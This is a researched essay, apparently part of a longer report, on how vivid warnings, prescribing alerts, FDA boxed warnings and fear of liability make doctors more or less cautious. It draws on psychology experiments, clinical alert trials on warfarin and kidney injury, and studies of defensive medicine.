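A doctor who prescribes less after reading about the aspirin, or after seeing the 8% figure, may be responding sensibly to evidence, but the story of the man on the kitchen floor provides no evidence about this patient. Real warnings tend to combine vivid detail with evidence. The Ontario physicians whose patients bled on warfarin had a vivid experience, but they may also have learned something useful, such as how well their clinic monitored the drug.

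### How a vivid warning might work

Vivid warnings may change choices through memory. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called availability. A doctor who has read about the man on the kitchen floor may think of him when the next patient needs warfarin, and so judge bleeding to be more common than it is. In a 1973 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played people a list of names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Listeners recalled more of the famous names, and 80 of 99 people wrongly thought that the sex with the famous names made up most of the list.

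This route may be slow. The guacamole had no effect on the mock jurors' immediate verdicts, but it did affect their verdicts two days later, when they had to rely on memory. If alerts work the same way, a vivid one would have little effect on the order on the screen and more on decisions later in the week, which a study of responses to the alert would not measure.

A vivid warning can also change choices through feeling. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this the affect heuristic, "affect" meaning a quick sense that something is good or bad. The warning calls up an image, the image brings a feeling, and the person judges the danger by the strength of the feeling. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a psychiatric patient, Mr. Jones. Of those who read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21%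 refused to discharge him. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit one, 41% refused. In follow-up work, the "20 out of every 100" wording brought to mind violent people, while "20%" suggested one man who would probably hurt nobody.

That experiment resembles the use of a risk advisor, since the clinicians were professionals reading a risk estimate. It also fits the broader argument that Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues made in *Risk as Feelings* (2001), that people's emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from their own assessment of it.

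A frightening outcome can also make people neglect probability, because they react to their mental picture of it, which is equally horrible whether the chance is 1% or 10%. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. A doctor who responded to bleeding as these students did to shocks would treat a 0.4% risk almost as seriously as a 4% risk.

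The shocks were imaginary, though. *A shocking experiment* (2007) used real shocks, and people weighted the probabilities much as they do in gambles for money. *Valuing Money and Things* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on fear. Anyone can multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock isn't a number, so people adjust less for its probability. Bleeds and strokes aren't numbers either, so doctors could make the same mistake without being frightened. But they could make it about strokes as well as bleeds, and might give warfarin to a patient with almost no chance of a stroke.

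### The evidence for a weak effect

In experiments, vivid messages often haven't been clearly more persuasive than plain ones, despite these mechanisms. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory work in 1982 and judged the effect of vividness to be "weak if existent at all". In 1988 Collins and colleagues suggested that the effect was partly an illusion. Their subjects rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but vividness did not change the subjects' attitudes. Someone who watches a doctor read an alarming alert could likewise overestimate its effect on the doctor.

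Vivid material can make a message less persuasive. In an experiment by Frey and Eagly, listeners agreed less with a recorded editorial when its language was concrete, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument. Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, proposed that vivid parts help a message if they fit its theme and hurt it otherwise. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* attributes the difference to whether the information available to people is favorable.

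Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants found stronger support for the effect. On average, vividness moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. The results varied a lot between experiments, and the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22 without the outliers. At 0.17, a reader of the vivid message would be more persuaded than a reader of the plain one only about 55% of the time.

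Even those figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola excluded experiments that reported a non-significant result without the data needed to calculate its size, which could raise the average. In all, they dropped 30 of 57 eligible articles because they could not get the text or the data. The smaller experiments also tended to report large positive effects, a common sign that negative results have gone unpublished, although a formal test for this was not quite significant (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions).

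For risk advisors, the breakdown by type of message matters more than the average. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. Personal testimony affected intentions more than other kinds of vivid material did, but only five experiments on intentions used it. Effects were also larger in experiments where people remembered more of the message, as the memory explanation predicts, though that comparison rests on eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions. Students made up about four fifths of the samples, and the meta-analysis did not cover people's later behavior.

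So a gruesome description of a bleed probably adds little, on average, to a plain statement that the drug can cause one. The plain statement may be enough to change choices by itself.

### Aversion to side effects

Erika Waters and colleagues have studied people who turn down a beneficial treatment once they hear that it has a side effect. Suppose a pill cuts a person's chance of a cancer from 10% to 5% but adds a 1% chance of an equally serious illness. The total chance of serious illness falls from 10% to about 6%, yet many people who would take the pill without the side effect refuse it.

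In *Explanations for side effect aversion in preventive medical treatment decisions* (2009), Waters and colleagues tested three explanations for why side effects put people off preventive treatment, using 5,379 people over the internet. People might keep gains and losses in separate mental accounts, in which case two small side effects should feel worse than one. They might be unable to do the arithmetic. Or the mere presence of a side effect might make the treatment seem bad, whatever the numbers. Only the last explanation fitted the results, and the number of side effects made no difference to people's willingness to be treated.

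If doctors react in the same way, cutting an alert from two minor side effects to one would have no effect. People in the vaccination experiments reacted similarly to an undetectable risk group, in that the mention of possible victims mattered more to them than the odds.

Changing how the numbers are presented can make people less averse to side effects, though not reliably. *Reducing aversion to side effects in preventive medical treatment decisions* (2007) reports that adding an array of stick figures to the probabilities reduced the aversion substantially, while adding a bar graph did not. The array did not reduce aversion by helping people judge the treatment's net benefit more accurately. Perhaps it helped because it also shows everyone who comes to no harm. That would explain why it calms people, whereas "20 out of every 100 patients" alarmed the clinicians judging Mr. Jones. But in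 *Aversion to side effects in preventive medical treatment decisions* (2007), people were highly averse to even small side effects whether the initial risk of disease appeared as a bar graph or as an array of figures.

Stating how often a side effect occurs may be simpler. In an experiment described by the UNC Eshelman School of Pharmacy, 999 people saw information about an imaginary drug, with or without numbers. They were more willing to take the drug when numbers were given for its side effects, and less willing when numbers were given for its benefits. Without numbers, people presumably overestimate how common both are. A language model that writes "warfarin can cause serious bleeding" without a figure is therefore using the more discouraging form.

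There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Of the 365 people who said they would accept a preventive heart drug in a Danish survey, *Determinants for acceptance of preventive treatment against heart disease*, only 156 (43%) said that information about possible side effects would not affect that decision. *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making*, a review, describes 43 people eligible for tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer. Two chose to take it, and the others mostly cited fear of side effects, especially blood clots and womb cancer. Some of them may have been right to refuse, given how they valued those outcomes.

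Almost all of this research is about people without medical training making decisions for themselves. Doctors have seen many patients take drugs with long lists of side effects and come to no harm, so they ought to react less strongly to such warnings. But they have to get the patient's agreement, and may pass on the warning when they do.

### The boxed warnings on antidepressants

The largest real-world case in which a frightening warning may have changed medical care involves antidepressants for young people. The FDA issued an advisory in 2003, then ordered a boxed warning in October 2004. This is its most serious kind of warning and appears on the label inside a bold black border. It first covered patients under 18, and the FDA extended it to young adults in 2007.

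The warning had a solid basis in randomized trials. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Pies, 2026) recounts the FDA's analysis of 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. Suicidal thoughts or behavior occurred in 4% of those on an antidepressant and 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody died by suicide, but most of the trials had excluded patients who were already suicidal.

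The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely at the start of treatment. For *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review in *Health Affairs*, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found 34 studies of what followed the warnings and relied on the 11 with the best protection against bias. Only one of the 11 measured monitoring, and it found no increase. According to Rogers, in *FDA antidepressant warnings of suicide risk among kids*, doctors followed the FDA's recommended schedule of contacts for fewer than 5% of young patients, about the same as before the warnings.

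According to The Hospitalist, the review found that visits to physicians for depression fell by 20 to 40% and antidepressant use by 20 to 50%. Poisonings with psychotropic drugs, which the researchers used as a proxy for suicide attempts, rose afterwards, as did suicide deaths. Some of this decline in care also occurred among adults whom the warnings did not cover. Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024) quotes Soumerai and colleagues as saying that the warnings may have ended up "frightening both physicians and youth".

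It is unclear how much of the fall came from doctors deciding against the drugs. In an analysis reported by Psychiatric News, Chen and Toh found that American children made fewer visits for depression after the advisory, but doctors prescribed an antidepressant at about 65% of those visits both before and after. So the change may have come earlier, when parents decided whether to seek help or doctors decided whether to diagnose depression. Singh, Prakash and colleagues also suggest that parents' reluctance to accept the drugs could explain some of the decline. An alert that only the doctor sees would not reach those parents.

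*The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* reports that psychotherapy did not increase as expected after the warning, but use of benzodiazepines (sedatives) and antipsychotics did. If the warning caused that increase, some patients exchanged the risks of antidepressants for those of other drugs.

The episode is a poor test of vividness because the FDA gave doctors new information as well as a black border around the warning, and the news media covered the story intensely. It is better evidence that a warning meant to increase monitoring can reduce treatment.

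### The dispute over suicides

Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, argue that the boxed warning on antidepressants was justified and that the evidence that it caused harm is weak. An influential 2007 study by Gibbons and colleagues had linked the warning to a rise in American youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. But the warning came in October 2004, too late to explain most of that year's suicides, and the rate hardly changed in 2005, although the 2003 advisory could have had an earlier effect. Studies of whole populations also cannot show whether the people who died had gone without treatment. In Manitoba, Canada, suicides rose after similar warnings, but Aboriginal youth accounted for a disproportionate share of them, and probably few of them had been taking antidepressants before the warnings.

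Spielmans and colleagues also criticize a 2014 *BMJ* study by Lu and colleagues, which found fewer antidepressant prescriptions and more poisonings. They object that antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point. That is true of the adolescents in the study, but only about 2% of them had been taking the drugs, so use fell by 31%. For every 100,000 adolescents, there were roughly 700 fewer users and 2 more poisonings, or one additional poisoning for every 350 who went without a drug. That ratio is not implausible, so the small change in prescribing doesn't rule out harm. However, an increase of 2 in 100,000 could easily have another cause.

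The measurement problem is more serious. Psychotropic drug poisonings capture only about 40% of suicide attempts, so a rise in poisonings might reflect a change in method rather than more attempts. Lu and colleagues had cited the work of two researchers in support of the measure, but both wrote in to call it a poor one. Completed suicides, which are much harder to misclassify, did not change in that study.

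Soumerai, quoted by Rogers, replies that the drop in treatment and the rise in suicide were too "sudden, simultaneous, and sweeping" to be a coincidence. That argument is strong for visits and prescriptions, which had been rising and then fell abruptly in very large samples, but weaker for suicide, which is rare enough that the yearly figures can change by chance. Lisa Fortuna of the American Psychiatric Association told Rogers that other causes of worsening mental health could explain the increase in suicide, though she considered the findings worth taking seriously.

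Spielmans and colleagues point out that antidepressant use among American youth later rose along with suicide attempts and deaths. This comparison has the same weakness as the studies they criticize, since worsening mental health would increase all three.

Whether the response was too cautious depends on who stopped getting treatment. Kao-Ping Chua, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan, told Rogers that it was unclear whether severely depressed young people had lost drugs they needed or others had stopped taking drugs they didn't need. In some trials, the harm of treatment was also larger than the FDA's average. In a publicly funded trial that Spielmans and colleagues discuss, 9.2% of adolescents on fluoxetine had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 2.7% on placebo and 4.7% on fluoxetine combined with cognitive behavioral therapy. A doctor who withheld medication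 from a mildly depressed teenager and arranged therapy could have been following the threshold model correctly. The fall in depression visits is harder to defend, because teenagers who never see a doctor get neither drugs nor therapy.

The effect on prescribing may not have lasted. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* covered the Netherlands and the UK from 2000 to 2010. Use of SSRIs, the main class of newer antidepressants, changed temporarily during bursts of news coverage about suicide risk, but doubled over the decade. In the US, Chua and colleagues found that antidepressant use rose sharply among teenage girls and young women during the COVID-19 pandemic, with the boxed warning still in place.

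In October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced that antidepressant leaflets would carry a boxed warning directing patients to information on suicidal thoughts. It also expected a card with key safety messages to come with the medicine. Its chief safety officer, Alison Cave, said the aim was "not to discourage use". Another leaflet, due in 2027, will cover benefits as well as risks, and patients will get it at their first appointment about the drugs.

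## Clinical alerts: ignored, obeyed or harmful

Doctors dismiss most prescribing alerts, which weakens the case that alerts make them too cautious. They do this even though an alert appears while they are writing the order, so it should be harder to overlook than a boxed warning on a leaflet, which reaches people before they face any particular decision. But doctors also sometimes obey alerts that they should have overridden.

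### How an alert fires

Most drug interaction alerts depend on a simple rule. *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Chazard, Boudry and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical rule as a pair of drugs, such as warfarin and the painkiller tramadol, and a possible outcome, such as blood that clots too slowly. The alert appears when both drugs are on a patient's record. The rule doesn't include the dose or how closely the ward is monitoring the patient.

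Chazard and colleagues took 149 drug interactions from the medical literature and checked how often the predicted outcomes occurred in 4,047 hospital stays in France, Denmark and Bulgaria. The patients were taking warfarin or a related drug. The outcomes were INR values of 5 or more, or 1.5 or less. The INR is a blood test that rises as clotting slows, and doctors usually aim for 2 to 3. None of the drugs they could analyze was associated with a significantly higher risk of the predicted result. When patients started the second drug, 47 drugs showed no significant association and 18 were associated with a lower risk.

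The interactions could still be harmful. Doctors who know about an interaction may prevent harm by lowering the dose or testing the blood more often. Very few patients took some of the drugs, and the researchers observed patients on both drugs only around the time the two overlapped, which left less time for an extreme result to appear. But harm that staff already prevent is a poor reason to interrupt them. Chazard and colleagues argue hospitals should also use observed risks like these to decide which alerts to show.

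### Why most alerts are false alarms

When danger is rare, most of the alerts from even an accurate system will be false. Suppose 1% of orders are dangerous, and the system flags 90% of the dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those are flagged. The other 9,900 are safe, but 990 of them are flagged too. Doctors therefore see 1,080 alerts, of which 90, or one in twelve, are true.

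| Version of the alert | True alerts per 10,000 orders | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Used only where 10% of orders are dangerous | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Catching every dangerous order barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. Cutting false alarms on safe orders, or showing the alert only for high-risk patients, raises it a lot. The same arithmetic applies to a red alert from a language model.

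A doctor who obeyed all 1,080 alerts would cancel 990 safe orders to stop 90 dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous order does more than 11 times as much harm as cancelling a safe one. If another drug works equally well, the patient loses almost nothing by switching, so the doctor should obey the alert even though it is probably wrong. The doctor may be right to override nearly all the alerts when there is no good substitute.

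### What override rates measure

A 2006 review found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) still cites that range. According to Chazard and colleagues, on average only 5 to 10% of interaction alerts prompt a clinician to reassess the prescription.

A high override rate doesn't show alert fatigue, which is a decline in response caused by the number, repetition or irrelevance of alerts. Doctors may have overridden the alert just as often on its first day. And if eleven alerts in twelve are false, a doctor could override 92% of them without making a mistake.

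Doctors may also override an alert and follow its advice later. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, which they had tested in a randomized trial at 15 primary care clinics. When the doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert proposed a blood-pressure drug, with the order already ticked. The doctor had to accept the proposal, put it off until the next visit or give a reason for overriding it.

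Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%. When they accepted an order, they usually didn't sign it. Even so, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert got care in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of control patients. Blood pressure also improved significantly more in the alert group. Many doctors had apparently closed the alert and then ordered the drug separately.

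In 650 of the 742 overrides, the doctor promised to repeat the blood-pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Samal and colleagues regard these as good clinical reasons to delay. Doctors may also have chosen them as the quickest way to close the alert box, which one doctor complained was keeping them from starting the visit. Some typed comments pointed to real errors in the advice. One read "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that an ACE inhibitor had once caused the patient dangerous swelling.

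Doctors could also be careless in accepting the advice. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient noticed the drug losartan on a visit summary and wrote to say that they had never taken it. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of attention, since some doctors read an alert before overriding it and others accept the advice without reading it.

### The near hard stop on warfarin

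A hospital that wants doctors to take an alert seriously can make it harder to dismiss. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of this approach at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

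The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to a new alert or to the usual phone call. The alert blocked the order with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To get past it, a clinician could call the pharmacy or enter that they were ordering the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians gave that reason only seven times.

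Few alerts of any kind have changed behavior as much as this one. The researchers counted a response as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 111 of the 194 alerts (57%). In the control group, the software silently recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder the drug on 20 of them (13.5%).

The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert, because the alert seemed so certain to work. The board later ended the trial early because the alert had disrupted four patients' treatment. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that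 these disruptions could have caused.

Only 52 patients in the alert group had set off the alert, so the four delays meant that about one in 13 of them went without a drug they needed for a time. The investigators looked only for delays that the alert had probably or definitely caused, so we can't tell from the trial how often patients wait for these drugs without an alert. They also didn't review the records of patients who got both drugs to see how many had bled. As Strom and Schinnar say, nobody can tell without that figure whether the alert did more harm than good.

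The alert's wording may have contributed to the warfarin delays. It included an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but none for patients who urgently needed warfarin. Clinicians who wanted to start warfarin saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic first.

The inconvenience could also have raised the clinicians' action threshold without making them more afraid of bleeding. In the earlier warfarin example, the threshold was 1/11, or about 9%. If a busy doctor counts the phone call to the pharmacy as a further loss of 1 unit, the threshold becomes 2/11, or about 18%. The patient with a 15% probability of needing the drug then goes without it, as if the doctor had overestimated the harm of a bleed.

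According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, which is sometimes the right choice, for instance for patients with HIV. Strom considers the interaction one of very few that have been shown to matter. Chazard and colleagues found no significant link between this antibiotic and a high INR, but they may have had too few patients to detect one. Strom still recommends hard stops for cases with no acceptable exception. Strom's example, given in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, is prescribing a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

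### Alerts about kidney injury

Yale researchers tested a pop-up alert about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It often has no symptoms, and doctors frequently miss it. The alert didn't block any action or mention any drug, and the researchers assumed it could do no harm. The ethics boards judged the risk so low that they let the team enroll patients without asking for consent.

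*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 6,030 patients in six hospitals. For half of them, whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the chart, a pop-up said that the patient had acute kidney injury and offered a list of tests. The alerts changed care slightly. For example, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for intravenous fluids within a day, compared with 34.8% of the control group. But the alerts did not improve outcomes. The kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the control group.

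In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 59 patients in the alert group died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 in the control group (8.6%). Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.31). In the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, but this difference could be due to chance.

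To find out why, Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids had overloaded patients' circulation, whether drugs or specialist consultations played a part, and whether many other alerts had worn clinicians down. None of these accounted for the deaths. The researchers suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important problems, or that larger hospitals have safeguards against mistakes that smaller ones lack. Clinicians may also have felt compelled to act, perhaps for fear of legal consequences.

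Chance is another possible explanation. Wilson and colleagues think it unlikely because the p-value was 0.003 and the control group's death rate matched the rate in the same hospitals before the trial. But although they had planned to compare hospitals, they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Across the whole trial, 8.9% of patients died in both the alert and control groups, and dividing a trial that found no overall difference often produces one group that looks harmed and another that looks helped. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Across the trial, the alert changed each recorded treatment or test for only a few patients per hundred, yet in these two hospitals it was associated with seven extra deaths per hundred. To cause that many, it would have had to change care there much more than elsewhere, or in ways that nobody measured. Wilson and colleagues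 present the finding as a hypothesis.

Later trials have not confirmed that kidney alerts kill patients, but they do show how much the content of an alert matters. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, gave clinicians an alert about specific drugs that might be harming the kidneys. Among 5,060 patients, clinicians stopped at least one such drug within a day for 61.1% of the alert group and 55.9% of the control group. The size of the change depended on the drug:

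| Type of drug | What guidelines said about stopping it | Stopped with the alert | Stopped without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs) | strongly recommended | 82% | 79% |
| Certain blood-pressure drugs (RAAS inhibitors) | consider it | 71% | 62% |
| Acid-reducing drugs (PPIs) | no guidance | 22% | 17% |

The alert had the least effect where the case for stopping was strongest, because most clinicians were already stopping those drugs. It had the largest effect on blood-pressure drugs, which experts disagree about stopping, and stopping them made no difference to patients' outcomes. Doctors may have followed the alert further than the evidence justifies, but this did no detectable harm, as pain, blood pressure and blood transfusions were similar in the two groups. Patients on acid-reducing drugs did somewhat better with the alert, but the improvement in the trial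 as a whole was not significant.

Doctors in Nanjing responded much more strongly. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that sent messages to clinicians' phones with the diagnosis, some general advice and a number to call for help. In the alert group, 82.6% of patients received new intravenous fluids within two days, compared with 61.8% of the control group. Urine tests nearly tripled, and use of NSAIDs within three days fell from 11% to 5%. Yet the alerts did not measurably improve kidney recovery or reduce deaths.

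*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies, including these three, with a total of 41,837 patients. Alerts had no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). They were associated with 45% more consultations with kidney specialists and 16% more dialysis. Doctors may have overreacted to the alerts, or they may have recognized patients who needed dialysis. Chen and colleagues rate the evidence for the increase in dialysis as very uncertain. Kidney injury was less likely to worsen when alerts came with advice on care, but the studies varied and more trials could change that result.

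### The wider record on prescribing

Of the 69 studies of prescribing alerts that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 found that the alerts improved prescribing. Randomized trials found improvement less often (8 of 13) than studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert or tracked prescribing over time (50 of 56). Many of the weaker studies didn't allow for seasonal changes, and journals may have favored positive results. Alerts about drug interactions, the kind that doctors complain about most, improved prescribing in only 5 of the 10 studies that tested them separately.

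In this review, an alert succeeded if prescribing changed in the intended direction, so the Pennsylvania trial counts as a success even though an ethics board stopped it. Another success was an alert that shortened courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Wound infections rose afterwards, although the researchers said they stayed within acceptable limits. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. The other 58 reported only changes in prescribing, so excessive caution could easily go unnoticed in them.

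In *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*, Colin, Octaviany and colleagues (2025) found that various electronic systems reduced medication errors by 15%. This provides little evidence about alerts, because they removed three of their 12 trials to make the results more consistent, and only one of the remaining trials was classified as an alert. That trial showed almost no effect (relative risk 0.97).

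### Alerts that urge treatment

An alert in the Swedish county of Östergötland warned doctors about the harm of not prescribing. In *A clinical decision support tool for improving adherence to guidelines*, Karlsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned all 43 primary care clinics in the county to have the alert or not. It appeared when staff opened the record of a patient with atrial fibrillation who was at risk of stroke but not taking an anticoagulant. Clicking on the alert showed the patient's yearly risk of stroke and a recommendation to consider treatment. The doctor could prescribe, postpone the decision or decline, but had to give a reason for declining.

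After a year, 73.0% of eligible patients in the alert group were on an anticoagulant, compared with 71.2% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinics' starting points, the alert raised the share of patients treated by 1.6 percentage points. About 30% of patients had been untreated at the start, so the alert got roughly one in twenty of the untreated patients onto the drug. Two earlier systems for the same purpose in primary care had shown no benefit.

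Strokes and other clots were about equally common in both groups, at 49 and 47 per 1,000 patients, which isn't surprising when so few patients changed treatment. The alert group had fewer serious bleeds (12 per 1,000 against 16). More anticoagulants should not cause fewer bleeds, so the difference was probably due to chance or to how clinics recorded bleeds.

The blood-pressure alert that Samal and colleagues studied also recommended treatment and had a larger effect. So alerts don't always lead doctors to do less, and the kidney alerts mostly led them to do more. The Pennsylvania alert blocked the order, whereas the Swedish doctors could carry on without prescribing, so the larger effect in Pennsylvania doesn't show that warnings against a drug are stronger than alerts recommending one.

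### Why doctors ignore some alerts and over-obey others

The Pennsylvania trial comes closest to showing clinicians ignoring a warning in one form and over-obeying the same warning in another. Those who got a phone call about the drug interaction usually went ahead with the order. Those whose order was blocked by a near hard stop usually did not, though they still reordered the drug after 43% of the alerts. The effort needed to proceed seems to explain much of the difference.

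Specific advice may also make an alert more effective. The messages in Nanjing listed things to do and changed care far more than the Yale pop-up, which mainly stated a diagnosis. But the hospitals differed in many other ways, and the doctors in Nanjing may have had less training in kidney disease and so more reason to follow the advice. An alert can also change little when doctors already do what it recommends, as the figures for NSAIDs show.

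The evidence is mixed on whether alerts lose their effect with repetition. The Pennsylvania alert worked best in its first three months, then gradually lost some of its effect. In the 2023 kidney trial, however, clinicians who had already seen many of the alerts responded about as much as those who had seen few. In the 2021 trial, the effect on patients did not change over time, although the software generated about 38 alerts per patient, including the silent ones in the control group. Alert fatigue may depend less on how often one alert appears than on how many useless ones appear alongside it, but these trials were not designed to separate the two.

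A bleeding warning that doctors can close with one click will probably change few decisions to prescribe warfarin, and some of those changes will be correct. If the hospital requires a phone call before the order can go through, doctors will drop many more orders. Whether patients benefit depends on how often the warning is right for patients like theirs and whether the doctors have another way to prevent strokes.

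## Blame, liability and defensive medicine

To override the Pennsylvania alert, a doctor had to make a phone call. Overriding an ordinary pop-up has no immediate consequence for the doctor, but the hospital's software usually keeps a record of it. If the doctor prescribes warfarin and the patient bleeds, the patient's lawyer can show that the doctor read a warning about bleeding and went ahead.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists four things that American patients who sue for malpractice have to prove: the doctor had a duty to treat them, the doctor fell short of professional standards, this failure caused an injury, and the injury did damage that a court can compensate. A recorded warning matters most to whether the doctor met professional standards, because a doctor who closed the warning has to explain why, whereas one who never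 saw a warning can argue that the danger was hard to foresee.

According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings on the scans themselves, which makes the record hard to miss. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the software, for instance after it flagged a patient as a suicide risk. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

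### How blame moves the action threshold

Blame can push a doctor towards prescribing or away from it, depending on which warnings are on record. In the warfarin example, the drug is worth 11p − 1 units to a patient whose probability of needing it is p. Suppose that 4% of patients on the drug bleed badly, and that the doctor loses 25 units in stress, time and reputation when a bleed follows a recorded warning. Each prescription then carries 0.04 × 25 = 1 unit of expected blame. This raises the doctor's threshold for prescribing from 9% to 18%, just as the phone call to the pharmacy did.

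Now suppose the software records a warning about stroke whenever the doctor leaves a patient untreated, and a stroke after this warning also brings the doctor 25 units of blame. The expected blame for not prescribing is then 25p units, because in this example every untreated patient who needs the drug has a stroke.

| Warnings on record | Doctor prescribes when p is above | Patients who get the wrong treatment |
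|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | none |
| Bleeding only | 18% | those between 9% and 18% go without the drug |
| Stroke only | 3% | those between 3% and 9% get the drug |
| Both | 6% | those between 6% and 9% get the drug |

When both warnings are on record, this doctor prescribes too much. Real doctors may expect less blame for a stroke than for a bleed, because the stroke seems to come from the disease, and that would raise the threshold for prescribing again.

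### Assurance and avoidance

Defensive medicine is care that departs from sound practice mainly because the doctor fears legal trouble. It takes two forms. In assurance, the doctor adds tests, referrals or treatments to show that nothing was overlooked. In avoidance, the only form that is inaction, the doctor stays away from legal risk, for example by turning down complicated patients or giving up a dangerous procedure. A doctor who reads a bleeding warning for warfarin might practice assurance by ordering a brain scan before prescribing the drug, or avoidance by cancelling the prescription.

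The best-known survey of defensive medicine is one that David Studdert and colleagues mailed to Pennsylvania doctors in May 2003. Chan's *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* says it covered 824 physicians in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including emergency medicine, neurosurgery and obstetrics. Fox News reported that 93% of them said they practiced defensive medicine and 92% ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals.

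These figures show that doctors believe lawsuits affect their work, but they are a poor guide to how much. A doctor can answer yes whether they order one unnecessary scan a year or one a day. Doctors also have several reasons for ordering a scan, such as local habit or a worried patient, and may not know which one decided it. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* adds that such surveys ignore differences between patients, although a doctor's fear of being sued varies from case to case. The timing may also have raised the numbers. Several large insurers had left Pennsylvania since 2000, the price of malpractice cover had risen sharply, and doctors had a political interest in saying that lawsuits harm patients.

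### Patients who cannot sue

A better test compares the care of patients who can sue with that of similar patients who cannot, which is possible in the US military. Active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Retirees and family members can sue, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital under contract to the military.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how liability affects hospital care. They compared the care active-duty patients received on and off base. Because base hospitals may differ from civilian ones in many other ways, they measured the same difference among families and retirees, who can sue in both places, and used it to correct the comparison. They also studied the closure of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

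Both methods gave about the same answer. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that inpatient spending was about 5% lower, and diagnostic testing 22% lower, when patients could not sue. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from the lower spending.

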